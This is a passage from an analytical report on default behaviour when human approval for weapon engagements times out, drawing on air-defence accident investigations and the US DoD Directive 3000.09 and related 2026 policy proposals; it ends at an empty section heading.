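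### After the weapon has left

During an attack on a fleeting ground target, a request for approval can time out after launch. Suppose an operator designates a vehicle through a drone's camera and the link fails before impact. The weapon can continue the attack, wait for the link to return, fly back or abort, for example by crashing somewhere empty. It can fly back only if it can land, and wait only if it has fuel to spare. If it waits, the vehicle may be gone by the time the link returns.

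Many ordinary missiles have no communications link, so they continue without further human input after launch. Scharre and Horowitz describe "fire and forget" weapons that nobody can recall once launched. Some lock on to a chosen target before launch. Others fly to a place and then switch on a seeker, so the person launching them has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended target is in view. A human has chosen the target in both cases, but the information may be old when the weapon arrives, for example after a cruise missile has flown for several hours.

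Some newer weapons, such as the Block IV version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile, have a link through which an operator can choose another target during the flight. The operator has a veto only while the link works, even if a manufacturer claims that an operator can abort "at any time". Designers decide separately whether the weapon continues when the link is lost. To learn this default, a buyer should ask what the weapon does after ten seconds of jamming, and should test it.

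Continuing an attack after the link fails is easier to defend when only a few seconds remain. If the link fails 10 s before impact, someone walking at 1.5 m/s could reach the target from at most 15 m away, so the operator would probably have seen them. With two minutes left, they could come from 180 m away. A target vehicle travelling at 15 m/s could be anywhere within 900 m after one minute, an area of about 2.5 km², and the area is four times as large after two minutes. A weapon that keeps searching as the area grows will find more vehicles that the operator never saw and is more likely to pick the wrong one.

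The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service in the early 1980s. According to CNAS, if it found no ship at the expected position, it searched across the distance the target could have sailed since launch. The Navy never fired it in combat and later retired it. Continuing by default was more reasonable at sea than it would be in a town, because there are fewer objects at sea that a missile could mistake for its target, though merchant ships would still be at risk.

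After the 1991 Gulf War, the American military tried a similar idea on land with LOCAAS, a small weapon meant to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles for targets that matched a stored library. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s could be anywhere in an area that size within about eight minutes. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared the risk of an unintended attack would grow with the size of the search area and length of the mission.

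CNAS explains the decision by a standard that the Pentagon later set out in DoD Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time should end it or request more input from an operator. A data link would have let LOCAAS request input, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something to attack. LOCAAS would also still have needed a default for when nobody answered. Ending the attack is safer for people on the ground, but it lets an enemy with a good jammer defeat every weapon with that default.

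The Israeli Harpy needs no default for a timed-out approval request because it attacks without requesting approval. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives at a radar that matches its instructions. The person who launches it knows the kind of target and the area, but not which radar it will hit. Radars are a fairly narrow class of target, since few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar, but Harpy cannot tell whether a radar it has found is beside a hospital. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found no other operational weapon that loitered and chose its own targets. Many loitering munitions now send video to an operator who selects the target, so their behaviour after a lost link matters a great deal.

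### The defaults side by side

| System or situation | Default if nobody answers | Who sets it | When it can be changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Hold fire | Crew, within their orders | Any time before launch, by approving the shot or changing mode |
| Patriot, automatic | Engage | Crew, within their orders | Before launch, by halting the engagement or changing mode; after launch, by aborting the interceptor |
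| Aegis, supervised automatic mode | Engage | Ship's crew, within their orders | By returning to human control, if there is time |
| Phalanx and similar guns, automatic | Engage | Crew, within their orders | Mostly before an attack or between shots |
| Vehicle active protection | Engage | Crew, by switching it on | Before an attack |
| Battery under centralized control, headquarters reachable but silent | Hold fire, except in self-defence | Higher commander | Whenever headquarters answers or delegates authority |
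| Battery out of contact | Its commander decides under existing orders | Higher commander, beforehand | When contact returns |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Continue | Designers; the user accepts it by launching | Before launch |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (retired) | Search, then attack a ship | Designers; the user accepted it by launching | Before launch |
| Harpy | Search, then attack a matching radar | Designers; the user sets the area and accepts the rest by launching | Before launch |

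## Accidents in which crews fired or held fire without an answer

Accident investigations are the best public evidence of how these defaults work in combat, but few concern a simple timeout. In the six cases below, crews either attacked friendly or civilian aircraft or failed to stop an attack on themselves. Only one, Iran's shootdown of an airliner in 2020, appears to involve a request to fire that went unanswered. In the other five, the crew already had the authority to fire, received an order, or never asked.

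| Incident | Default in force | Did a request to fire go unanswered? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, May 1987 | Hold, with the ship's last-ditch gun on standby | No, nobody asked in time | Two missiles hit the ship; 37 dead |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | A rule that allowed self-defence | No, the crew didn't need to ask | Patriot destroyed the aircraft; 2 dead |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Hold while launchers were on standby, then engage | No, headquarters gave an order | Patriot destroyed the aircraft; 1 dead |
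| Flight PS752, January 2020 | Hold | Yes, according to Iran | Two missiles fired at an airliner; 176 dead |
| Tower 22, January 2024 | Hold | No, nobody assessed the radar track | A drone hit the living quarters; 3 dead, more than 70 wounded |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | The captain decides, and superiors can stop the shot | No, but nobody stopped the shots | One fighter lost, one narrowly missed; no deaths |

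### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display identified a target as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired after getting no reply. The target was a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait, and both airmen died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the crew had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

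The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence and The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). FlightGlobal (2004) put it at less than a minute and added that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Some accounts give ten seconds.

The difference matters because the crew couldn't have consulted anyone in ten seconds. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If each of those two links took 10 s in each direction, the radio exchange alone would have taken 40 s, leaving headquarters 20 s to decide. The crew could therefore have referred the decision, but only if they had started almost at once, and their rules didn't require them to refer it.

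The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. On that evidence, holding fire briefly and then checking again would probably have saved two lives, even if headquarters had never replied.

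The crew couldn't have known this. FlightGlobal gave the range of the engagement as 25 km, which a missile flying at an illustrative 800 m/s would cover in about 31 s. If the missile had been real, waiting half a minute could have killed them. They might have gained time by switching off the radar, since an anti-radiation missile needs a signal to follow. But some missiles store the location of the signal's source, and the troops whom the battery was protecting would have lost their defence against ballistic missiles while the radar was off.

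The crew acted on a poor pre-authorized rule. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat. An RAF source told FlightGlobal that "many coalition aircraft" could meet Patriot's engagement criteria.

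Under the rule, a missing IFF reply also counted as evidence of an enemy. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. The battery could check encrypted replies but lacked the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have mattered less than the inquiry's finding suggests, because a transponder without power probably wouldn't have replied in either mode.

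The two governments largely agreed about responsibility. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence by the crew. These findings put much of the responsibility on the people who wrote the rule and the classification criteria long before the flight. The crew still had to decide whether to fire, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

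### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders adopted a standby workaround to force a second check before any launch. It failed within eleven days, when Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq on 2 April 2003 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described one of them, a summary released by US Central Command. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected what it took to be a missile heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the headquarters ordered the launch of two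 missiles.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired by itself.

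According to Central Command, headquarters received a report and wrongly authorized fire in response. According to Hawley, the system treated an order to bring the launchers to ready as consent to fire. The two accounts may describe the same order, since bringing the launchers to ready had the effect of a command to fire, and a short public summary could easily have called it one. Hawley's account also explains the standby arrangement, and he spoke to the officer who led the Army's inquiry, but he published it 14 years after the event.

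In both versions, the second battery's report made things worse because the headquarters treated it as confirmation. If the same interference or misleading radar return fooled both batteries, the second report added almost no evidence.

Hawley also explains how firing at a missile that didn't exist could kill a pilot. The interceptor switches on its own seeker near the expected target. The seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 instead. The case for engaging incoming munitions by default assumes that a needless launch wastes little more than an interceptor. That assumption fails if the interceptor can hit something else, so a commander who allows automatic fire at missiles also needs to know which aircraft are nearby.

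Someone could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to do so. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. The people watching believed two batteries had confirmed the missile, so it is hard to see what would have prompted an abort.

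Hawley reported in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that standby nevertheless became standard practice in some units before the Army replaced it with a feature called Weapon Safe. Operators using Weapon Safe must explicitly consent to each engagement, so crews can prepare the launchers without giving permission to fire. This is approval control, and a crew can choose it and keep the rest of the system's automation.

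### Taking away the authority to fire

The Air Force responded more drastically, withdrawing even the authority to fire in self-defence. After that, a battery that got no answer had to hold fire, whatever its radar showed.

Hawley wrote that the restriction took Patriot "out of the fight, so to speak". By his own account, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, which he attributed to luck, so the restriction was never tested during the campaign. It did no harm in the weeks that followed, but it could have if Iraq had fired another salvo.

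Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. As a rough estimate, if the restriction had applied from the start and every request had timed out, the units would have spared both aircraft but let all nine missiles through. Holding fire would then have been the better policy only if losing an aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

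This comparison makes the restriction look worse than it was. The Air Force would probably have answered some requests in time, and some missiles would have landed in empty desert. If only three of the nine would have hit anything important, the break-even ratio falls to 1.5. Many commanders would put the loss of a friendly aircraft and its crew above that.

The shootdowns also did harm that a count of lost aircraft leaves out. On 25 March, between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the jet, according to FlightGlobal. Pilots who fear their own side's missiles may attack the batteries or avoid the airspace they protect, and each wrongful engagement makes both more likely.

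### Flight PS752 and the undelivered message

On 8 January 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a counterattack, but it had kept its airspace open, and other airliners had taken off safely that morning.

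In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators attributed the misidentification to a mobile missile unit whose crew had failed to realign its radar after moving it. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared on a false heading. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. The unit's procedures prohibited an operator who couldn't reach the centre from firing without an order. He fired anyway, and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

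The default was therefore to hold fire, but the operator fired anyway. A human decided to kill the target, but the procedure required someone else to make that decision. Under American practice, by contrast, the commander of a battery that loses contact may fire under existing orders. The Iranian operator acted as though he had that authority.

A written rule to hold fire can't stop a crew from firing if the launcher still works without approval. Engineers could have made the launcher require a code from the coordination centre, which would have saved the aircraft if Iran's account is correct. But a unit with such a lock can't fire if an enemy cuts its communications, which an air defence crew would expect at the start of a real attack. A commander may reasonably accept that risk next to an open international airport and refuse it at an isolated missile base.

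The ten-second figure for this case comes from Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then head of the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force. Three days after the shootdown, he said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and that the operator's communications had been disrupted. In the investigators' account, the operator took longer than that to detect the aircraft, follow it, send his message and wait before firing. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last stage, when the operator believed that a cruise missile was about to reach its target. Even so, a ten-second limit doesn't explain the second missile, because the operator had considerably longer to look at the track before firing it.

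In June 2021, a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government reported that it had found no evidence that senior officials ordered or planned the shootdown. The team thought the operator had probably acted on his own, and both findings support Iran's version. But it considered Iran's explanation incomplete and poorly supported, and it put much more weight on the failures of the senior commanders and officials who had left the airspace open.

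A misaligned radar can explain a false heading, but it can't make a climbing airliner look like a low-flying cruise missile in every respect. The claim that the operator's message was never delivered is harder to assess, because it rests mainly on the account of the Iranian government, which has a strong interest in blaming a single operator and a bad radio link. Of these cases, PS752 comes closest to a documented timeout, but the timeout is among the facts outsiders have been least able to check.

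### Five minutes without a cease-fire

In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles, about a minute apart, at two American Super Hornets returning over the Red Sea to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet was lost, but its crew ejected before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

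The ship's captain decided to shoot because he mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles, several of which had been fired at the group that night. Navy investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025) and also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's systems. Approval control would have made no difference, since the captain had the authority to approve the shot and was himself mistaken.

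The ship's equipment had given him poor information. Its IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the watchstanders on duty didn't know the IFF wasn't working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, so they labelled the two jets "unknown". As with the Tornado, an aircraft's failure to identify itself came to look like evidence that it was hostile.

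The carrier group's staff could have stopped the firing. Marine Corps Times reported that at 11:25 p.m. GMT the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes.

If a ship may keep firing unless a superior objects, this was veto control, but the veto came very slowly. Both launches occurred between 11:25 and 11:26, so a cease-fire order after five minutes came about four minutes too late to prevent the second. Even a quick order might have failed, because the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire, according to The War Zone. For a veto to work, someone must notice the error, send the order and get through to a crew that is busy fighting, and at least two of these steps went wrong here.

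U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cited a lack of joint training and cohesion, and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where people didn't speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. The Navy didn't blame a default. According to The War Zone, the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A staff that hardly knows a ship is less likely to overrule its captain within seconds, so a commander shouldn't count on a veto that the staff has rarely practised using.

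### The Stark holds fire

Crew members can also die when a ship holds fire. On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, which never fired, and 37 sailors died.

The Stark's crew knew about the jet well before it attacked, because an American radar plane was tracking it and passing on its position. They also knew it was Iraqi. Iraqi aircraft regularly flew down the Gulf to attack tankers trading with Iran, and they had not attacked American warships. In the last few minutes the Stark twice radioed the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The crew didn't treat this silence as hostile, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 treated a missing reply as a sign of attack. Both judgements were wrong, so a target's failure to answer is poor evidence unless the crew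 knows how often harmless aircraft fail to answer.

A formal Navy investigation under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed the ship to defend itself. It blamed the captain and his watch officers for failing to prepare for an attack. The captain wasn't in the ship's combat information centre as the jet approached, and the crew learned of the missiles only when a lookout saw one coming, seconds before it hit.

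Misjudgement explains this loss better than a slow answer does. The officers identified the contact correctly but misjudged its intention, so they saw no urgent need to ask for permission or to fire. The default mattered at the end, because the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and could not fire.

Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but this is far from certain. The gun was near the stern and the missiles came from ahead, so the ship's superstructure may have blocked it. Leaving the gun on automatic through months of patrols in a crowded Gulf would also have put other aircraft at risk. Turning the ship to clear the gun's view would have been a useful delaying action, but only if someone had judged the jet dangerous several minutes earlier.

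Less than 14 months later, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the same waters after mistaking it for a fighter, killing 290 people. Captains in the Gulf still remembered the attack on the Stark. That memory can't explain the second disaster by itself, but the sequence resembles what Dekker and Woods expected of air traffic controllers, that they would step in earlier after a close call. A force that has just had a ship hit after holding fire may set its next threshold for firing too low.

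### Four minutes at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, while most of its 350 troops were asleep. The attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people.

The first explanations conflicted. Two days later, The Boston Globe's *Mix-up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, US officials say* (2024) reported that the defenders had mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base. The following week, The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported an early military assessment that the drone had flown too low for the radar to detect. The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) described from a heavily redacted copy, found instead that the radar had picked up an unknown object that nobody assessed.

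Shortly after 4 a.m. the base received a warning that militias had discussed a drone attack. At 5:30 the watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land. A minute later, while the team and its surveillance camera were still following the American drone, an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. The explosion came at 5:35. At 50 m/s, roughly the speed of the slow drone in the earlier example, the attacker would have been about 12 km away when it first appeared.

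Nobody sent a request for approval, so none timed out, although four minutes is a long time to decide by the standards of air defence. Troops told investigators that they hadn't seen the drone, only two objects they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The crew held fire because they never considered doing anything else, and inattention and failed assessment explain the loss better than the default does.

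Engaging by default would have done little, because the base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone. Army Central had turned down a request for one four months earlier. The base had only electronic systems for disabling drones or disrupting their course. Starting these automatically might have stopped the attacking drone, or it might have brought down the American drone that was landing. Investigators thought the militants could have timed the attack to coincide with the landing, which would be a good way to exploit either default.

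Someone at the base could have ordered everyone to take cover, a less drastic step than firing, but nobody did. Investigators found that an enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift instead of an officer, and that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". An alarm could have had its own default, such as sounding if nobody had assessed an approaching object within a minute. That would have given people up to three minutes to reach a bunker, without the crew having to fire at anything.

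The threshold for an alarm can be very low, because a false alarm only wakes a few hundred people, but it can't be zero. The base's radars didn't distinguish drones from other objects, so birds could have set off an automatic alarm night after night until people stopped getting up. The timer would have needed some filter for speed or heading, and a crew that tracked how often the alarm went off.

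On 1 March 2026, in the opening hours of the American war with Iran, a drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reported that no radar or other defence had detected it and that no alarm sounded. Soldiers leaving their bunkers after an all-clear heard it for about ten seconds. Without a detection, there was nothing to refer to a human or to start a timer, so a different default could not have helped, though better sensors would have.

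### What these cases can't show

In 2003, two of 11 American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, a share often reported as 18%. The sample is so small that, if the engagements were independent draws from a stable process, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 2% and 52%. The chance that Patriot would fire on a given friendly flight was tiny, because coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. That risk per flight matters to a pilot, and the share of launches that are wrong matters to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch order. The choice of default depends on the share of timed-out requests that involved friendly aircraft, which neither figure measures.

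Timeouts that end harmlessly are rarely investigated. Suppose 1,000 requests time out under a default of holding fire, and 990 of the targets turn out to be friendly, lost or heading somewhere else. The other ten hit something. Investigators would write ten reports, and anyone who read only those would conclude that holding fire always fails. The same selection makes a default of engaging look worse than it is, because a correct automatic shot gets less scrutiny than one that kills a friendly pilot. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. None ended in a loss, and the Army left the war more confident in automatic mode.

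The surviving records also have gaps. The Army withheld more than half of its report on Tower 22, which is over 4,500 pages long, and the Navy redacted many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. Iran investigated its own armed forces. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a warning sign look clearer than it did to someone watching dozens of tracks.

Even a complete record wouldn't show what another default would have done. The RAF inquiry's view that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado is about as good as such evidence gets, because it rests on how the software would have treated a known flight path. But it doesn't cover the next track, which might have been a real missile. The Stark is harder to judge because a captain who wanted the protection of an automatic gun in the last two minutes of the attack would have had to leave it on automatic for weeks beforehand, and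 nobody can know which other aircraft would have flown too close.

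## Directives, laws and proposed rules on unanswered requests

Most of the crews in these accidents worked under rules of engagement, which commanders write for a particular operation. Governments set wider limits on which defaults a commander may choose. Few of these texts mention timeouts, so a designer must infer what they require from rules about other things.

The most detailed text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs how the American military develops and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It replaced the 2012 version, and some of the changes affect what a weapon may do when a request for human approval goes unanswered.

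### Ending an attack that exceeds its limits

The directive's closest provision to a rule on unanswered requests is its clause on engagement limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and any other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

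Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition to destroy a missile launcher within ten minutes, inside a square 4 km across. After ten minutes the munition hasn't found the launcher, so it sends the operator a request for more time. It may continue if the operator agrees, but it must end the attack if the operator refuses, doesn't notice the request or never receives it. The default outside the time and area limits is therefore to hold fire.

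The 2012 version required the weapon to terminate the engagement or "seek" more input. A munition that requests input, gets no reply and carries on has sought input without obtaining it, so a lawyer could have argued that the older wording allowed this. It seems unlikely, though, that the drafters meant a request alone to be enough. The 2023 wording leaves much less room for the argument.

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, pointed out another change in the same clause. The older text limited only the duration of an engagement, while the new text also limits its area. He concluded that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The time limit may be more dependable in practice, because a munition under heavy jamming can lose track of its position while its clock still works.

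The clause lets the commander choose the default within the limits. If the commander intends a battery to fire at any incoming missile that the operator hasn't vetoed within 8 s, firing after 8 s of silence is consistent with that intention. The clause is only as strict as the limits. A commander who lets a munition search a whole province for a day has limited the time and area, but those limits give the people who live there very little protection.

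### How the default changes a weapon's category

Under the directive, a *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. A weapon under approval control is therefore semi-autonomous, while one under veto control is autonomous, even if it sends its operator a request about every target.

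Operators can also select a "specific target group", which the 2023 directive defines as a discrete group such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't count. An operator who approves an attack on four drones flying together has selected all four and needn't answer again for each one. But a rule that covers any object faster than 200 m/s describes a class, so a battery that fires under that rule without requesting approval is autonomous. Scharre considered this definition the most significant clarification in the new text.

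A semi-autonomous weapon may also choose when to fire at a target that an operator has selected. If an engagement will leave little time for approval, designers can therefore have the system ask early. The operator might approve an attack while a drone is still far away, and the software would then launch at the best moment without asking again. This avoids a timeout just before launch, but the operator has to decide using an early and perhaps poor track, and needs a way to withdraw approval if the track changes.

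A weapon's category determines who must approve it. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but several kinds are exempt.

| What the weapon does at a timeout | Category | Extra senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire, and has no mode in which it selects its own targets | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Continues towards a vehicle that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
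| Fires at a missile or aircraft during a time-critical or saturation attack on a crewed ship or base | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Jams a drone | Autonomous | No |
| Fires at a vehicle that no operator selected | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

This ranking mostly agrees with the expected-cost thresholds, which were low for rockets and high for unchecked vehicles, but it agrees less well for aircraft with crews. The exemption for defending ships and bases covers "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, and Scharre includes aircraft among them. A jet with two people aboard therefore falls into the same class as a rocket, although its threshold was far higher. The exemption means that the three officials needn't examine the default. The directive still requires testing and a legal review for both kinds of target, so the exemption doesn't allow a commander to fire at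 just any aircraft when a request times out.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 wording seemingly required all three officials to request the waiver together, but as Scharre observed, one of them can now request it alone.

### Losing the link

The 2012 directive covered lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, such as missiles carried by a drone. If the link degraded or failed, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage a target that an authorized operator hadn't already selected. If a drone sent its operator a picture of a truck and lost the link before the reply, it had to hold fire. A missile already flying towards a truck the operator had chosen could continue.

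The 2023 directive has no such clause, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs the senior review. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the old clause, so it was not an absolute ban. But the old clause gave engineers an explicit rule for lost links, which they now have to infer from the definition.

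Link failures matter more for the remote defences that the 2023 directive exempts from review. In Scharre's reading, the old exemption required a supervised autonomous weapon to be in the same place as the people it defended, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new exemption also covers networked defence, where the weapon may be elsewhere. If a gun on a hill 5 km from a base loses its link, an operator at the base cannot veto a shot or reach the power switch. Under veto control, the gun could keep firing at anything it classified as hostile.

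The directive arguably rules out such a design. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon system fails. The 2023 definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. On a strict reading, the gun must either have a second means of shutdown or hold fire when it loses the link.

The text can also be read more loosely, because it doesn't define "unacceptable". An operator who can stop a gun only after its first burst may still meet the definition if one burst does tolerable harm. The directive also states that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A base commander could use that sentence to defend a gun that keeps working under jamming, since an enemy who can stop every gun with a jammer will probably do so just before an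 attack.

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels is harder to justify. Scharre noticed that it lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon guarding an uncrewed boat could therefore engage by default without the extra review, even when an attack develops slowly enough for a person to answer a request for approval. Holding fire would usually risk only a boat with nobody aboard, which is a weak reason to fire at an unidentified aircraft.

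### Human judgment without a human in the loop

American officials often say the directive requires a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive, calls this a myth. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its drafters deliberately left out any mention of a loop.

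As an example, Horowitz writes that a human normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, but an operator who faces more threats than a person can handle may switch it to automatic. He says human judgment enters when a commander authorizes the gun's use and when the operator changes the mode. He applies the same reasoning to a future missile that would use image recognition to find an enemy aircraft after losing contact with its operator. Nobody could override it after launch, but a commander would have authorized the attack and an operator would have launched the missile.

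Horowitz is right about the text, so the directive allows a weapon to fire when a request times out, but some weapons that do this may not comply. The directive gives no test for whether a level of judgment is "appropriate", so it is unclear whether a one-second veto would count, or a mode that an operator switched on six hours earlier.

An earlier decision is also less useful if the people on duty don't know about it, as may have happened before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. The 2023 directive partly addresses this. Its standard for an understandable interface now includes clearly showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A screen that reads only "awaiting response" would not meet this standard.

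### An update ordered for September 2026

The directive may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, which made the update due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

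The order for the update calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. It doesn't mention unanswered requests, and its wording could support either firing or holding fire by default. If only a battalion headquarters has the authority to approve a shot, respecting that authority means holding fire until the headquarters replies. But if the headquarters has approved a rule in advance, a battery that fires under the rule also respects its authority.

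The Pentagon has an explicit rule for a different kind of unanswered request. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 meant to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. If an official doesn't respond to a request for approval within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. The request is neither approved nor denied by default, and the question goes to someone more senior. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on using the systems in combat.

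A battery could do something similar by referring a target to two officers at once and acting on the first answer. In the worked example, where one operator leaves 40 of 100 requests unanswered after 11 s, two operators who respond independently would leave about 16. Passing the request to a second officer only after the first fails to reply would help less, because waiting for the first uses up part of the window. Either arrangement would still need a default for the remaining requests.

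### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition, according to the article. To make the phrase more specific, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate, and that the weapon have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. It would also write the directive's review process into law.

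These requirements would rule out a weapon that nobody can stop, but they don't specify whether a human must approve an engagement or only be able to veto it. A veto is a method of intervention, so a weapon that fires after 10 s of silence could meet the requirements. Manual control is a good fail-safe when the software is at fault and the crew are alert. But if the crew haven't answered a request, switching to manual control means holding fire, perhaps during an attack they haven't noticed.

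The committee's demand for records may be more useful. Weapons would have to keep the data and logic behind their target selections, and the Pentagon would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could help estimate the share of timed-out targets that are really hostile, which is the largest unknown in the expected-cost calculation. But if a request times out and the aircraft then flies harmlessly past, the event might not count as a failure or a near miss. The repository would need to include those cases, or it would have the same bias as the accident reports.

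The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against a capable enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing a default properly is expensive because it requires jamming the link, overloading the crew and recording what the weapon does.

None of this was law in early October 2026. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, written after the start of that month, described the final bill's contents as still open. It was referring to another part of the Senate draft, a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the weapons provisions depend on the same bill.

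### A five-second minimum

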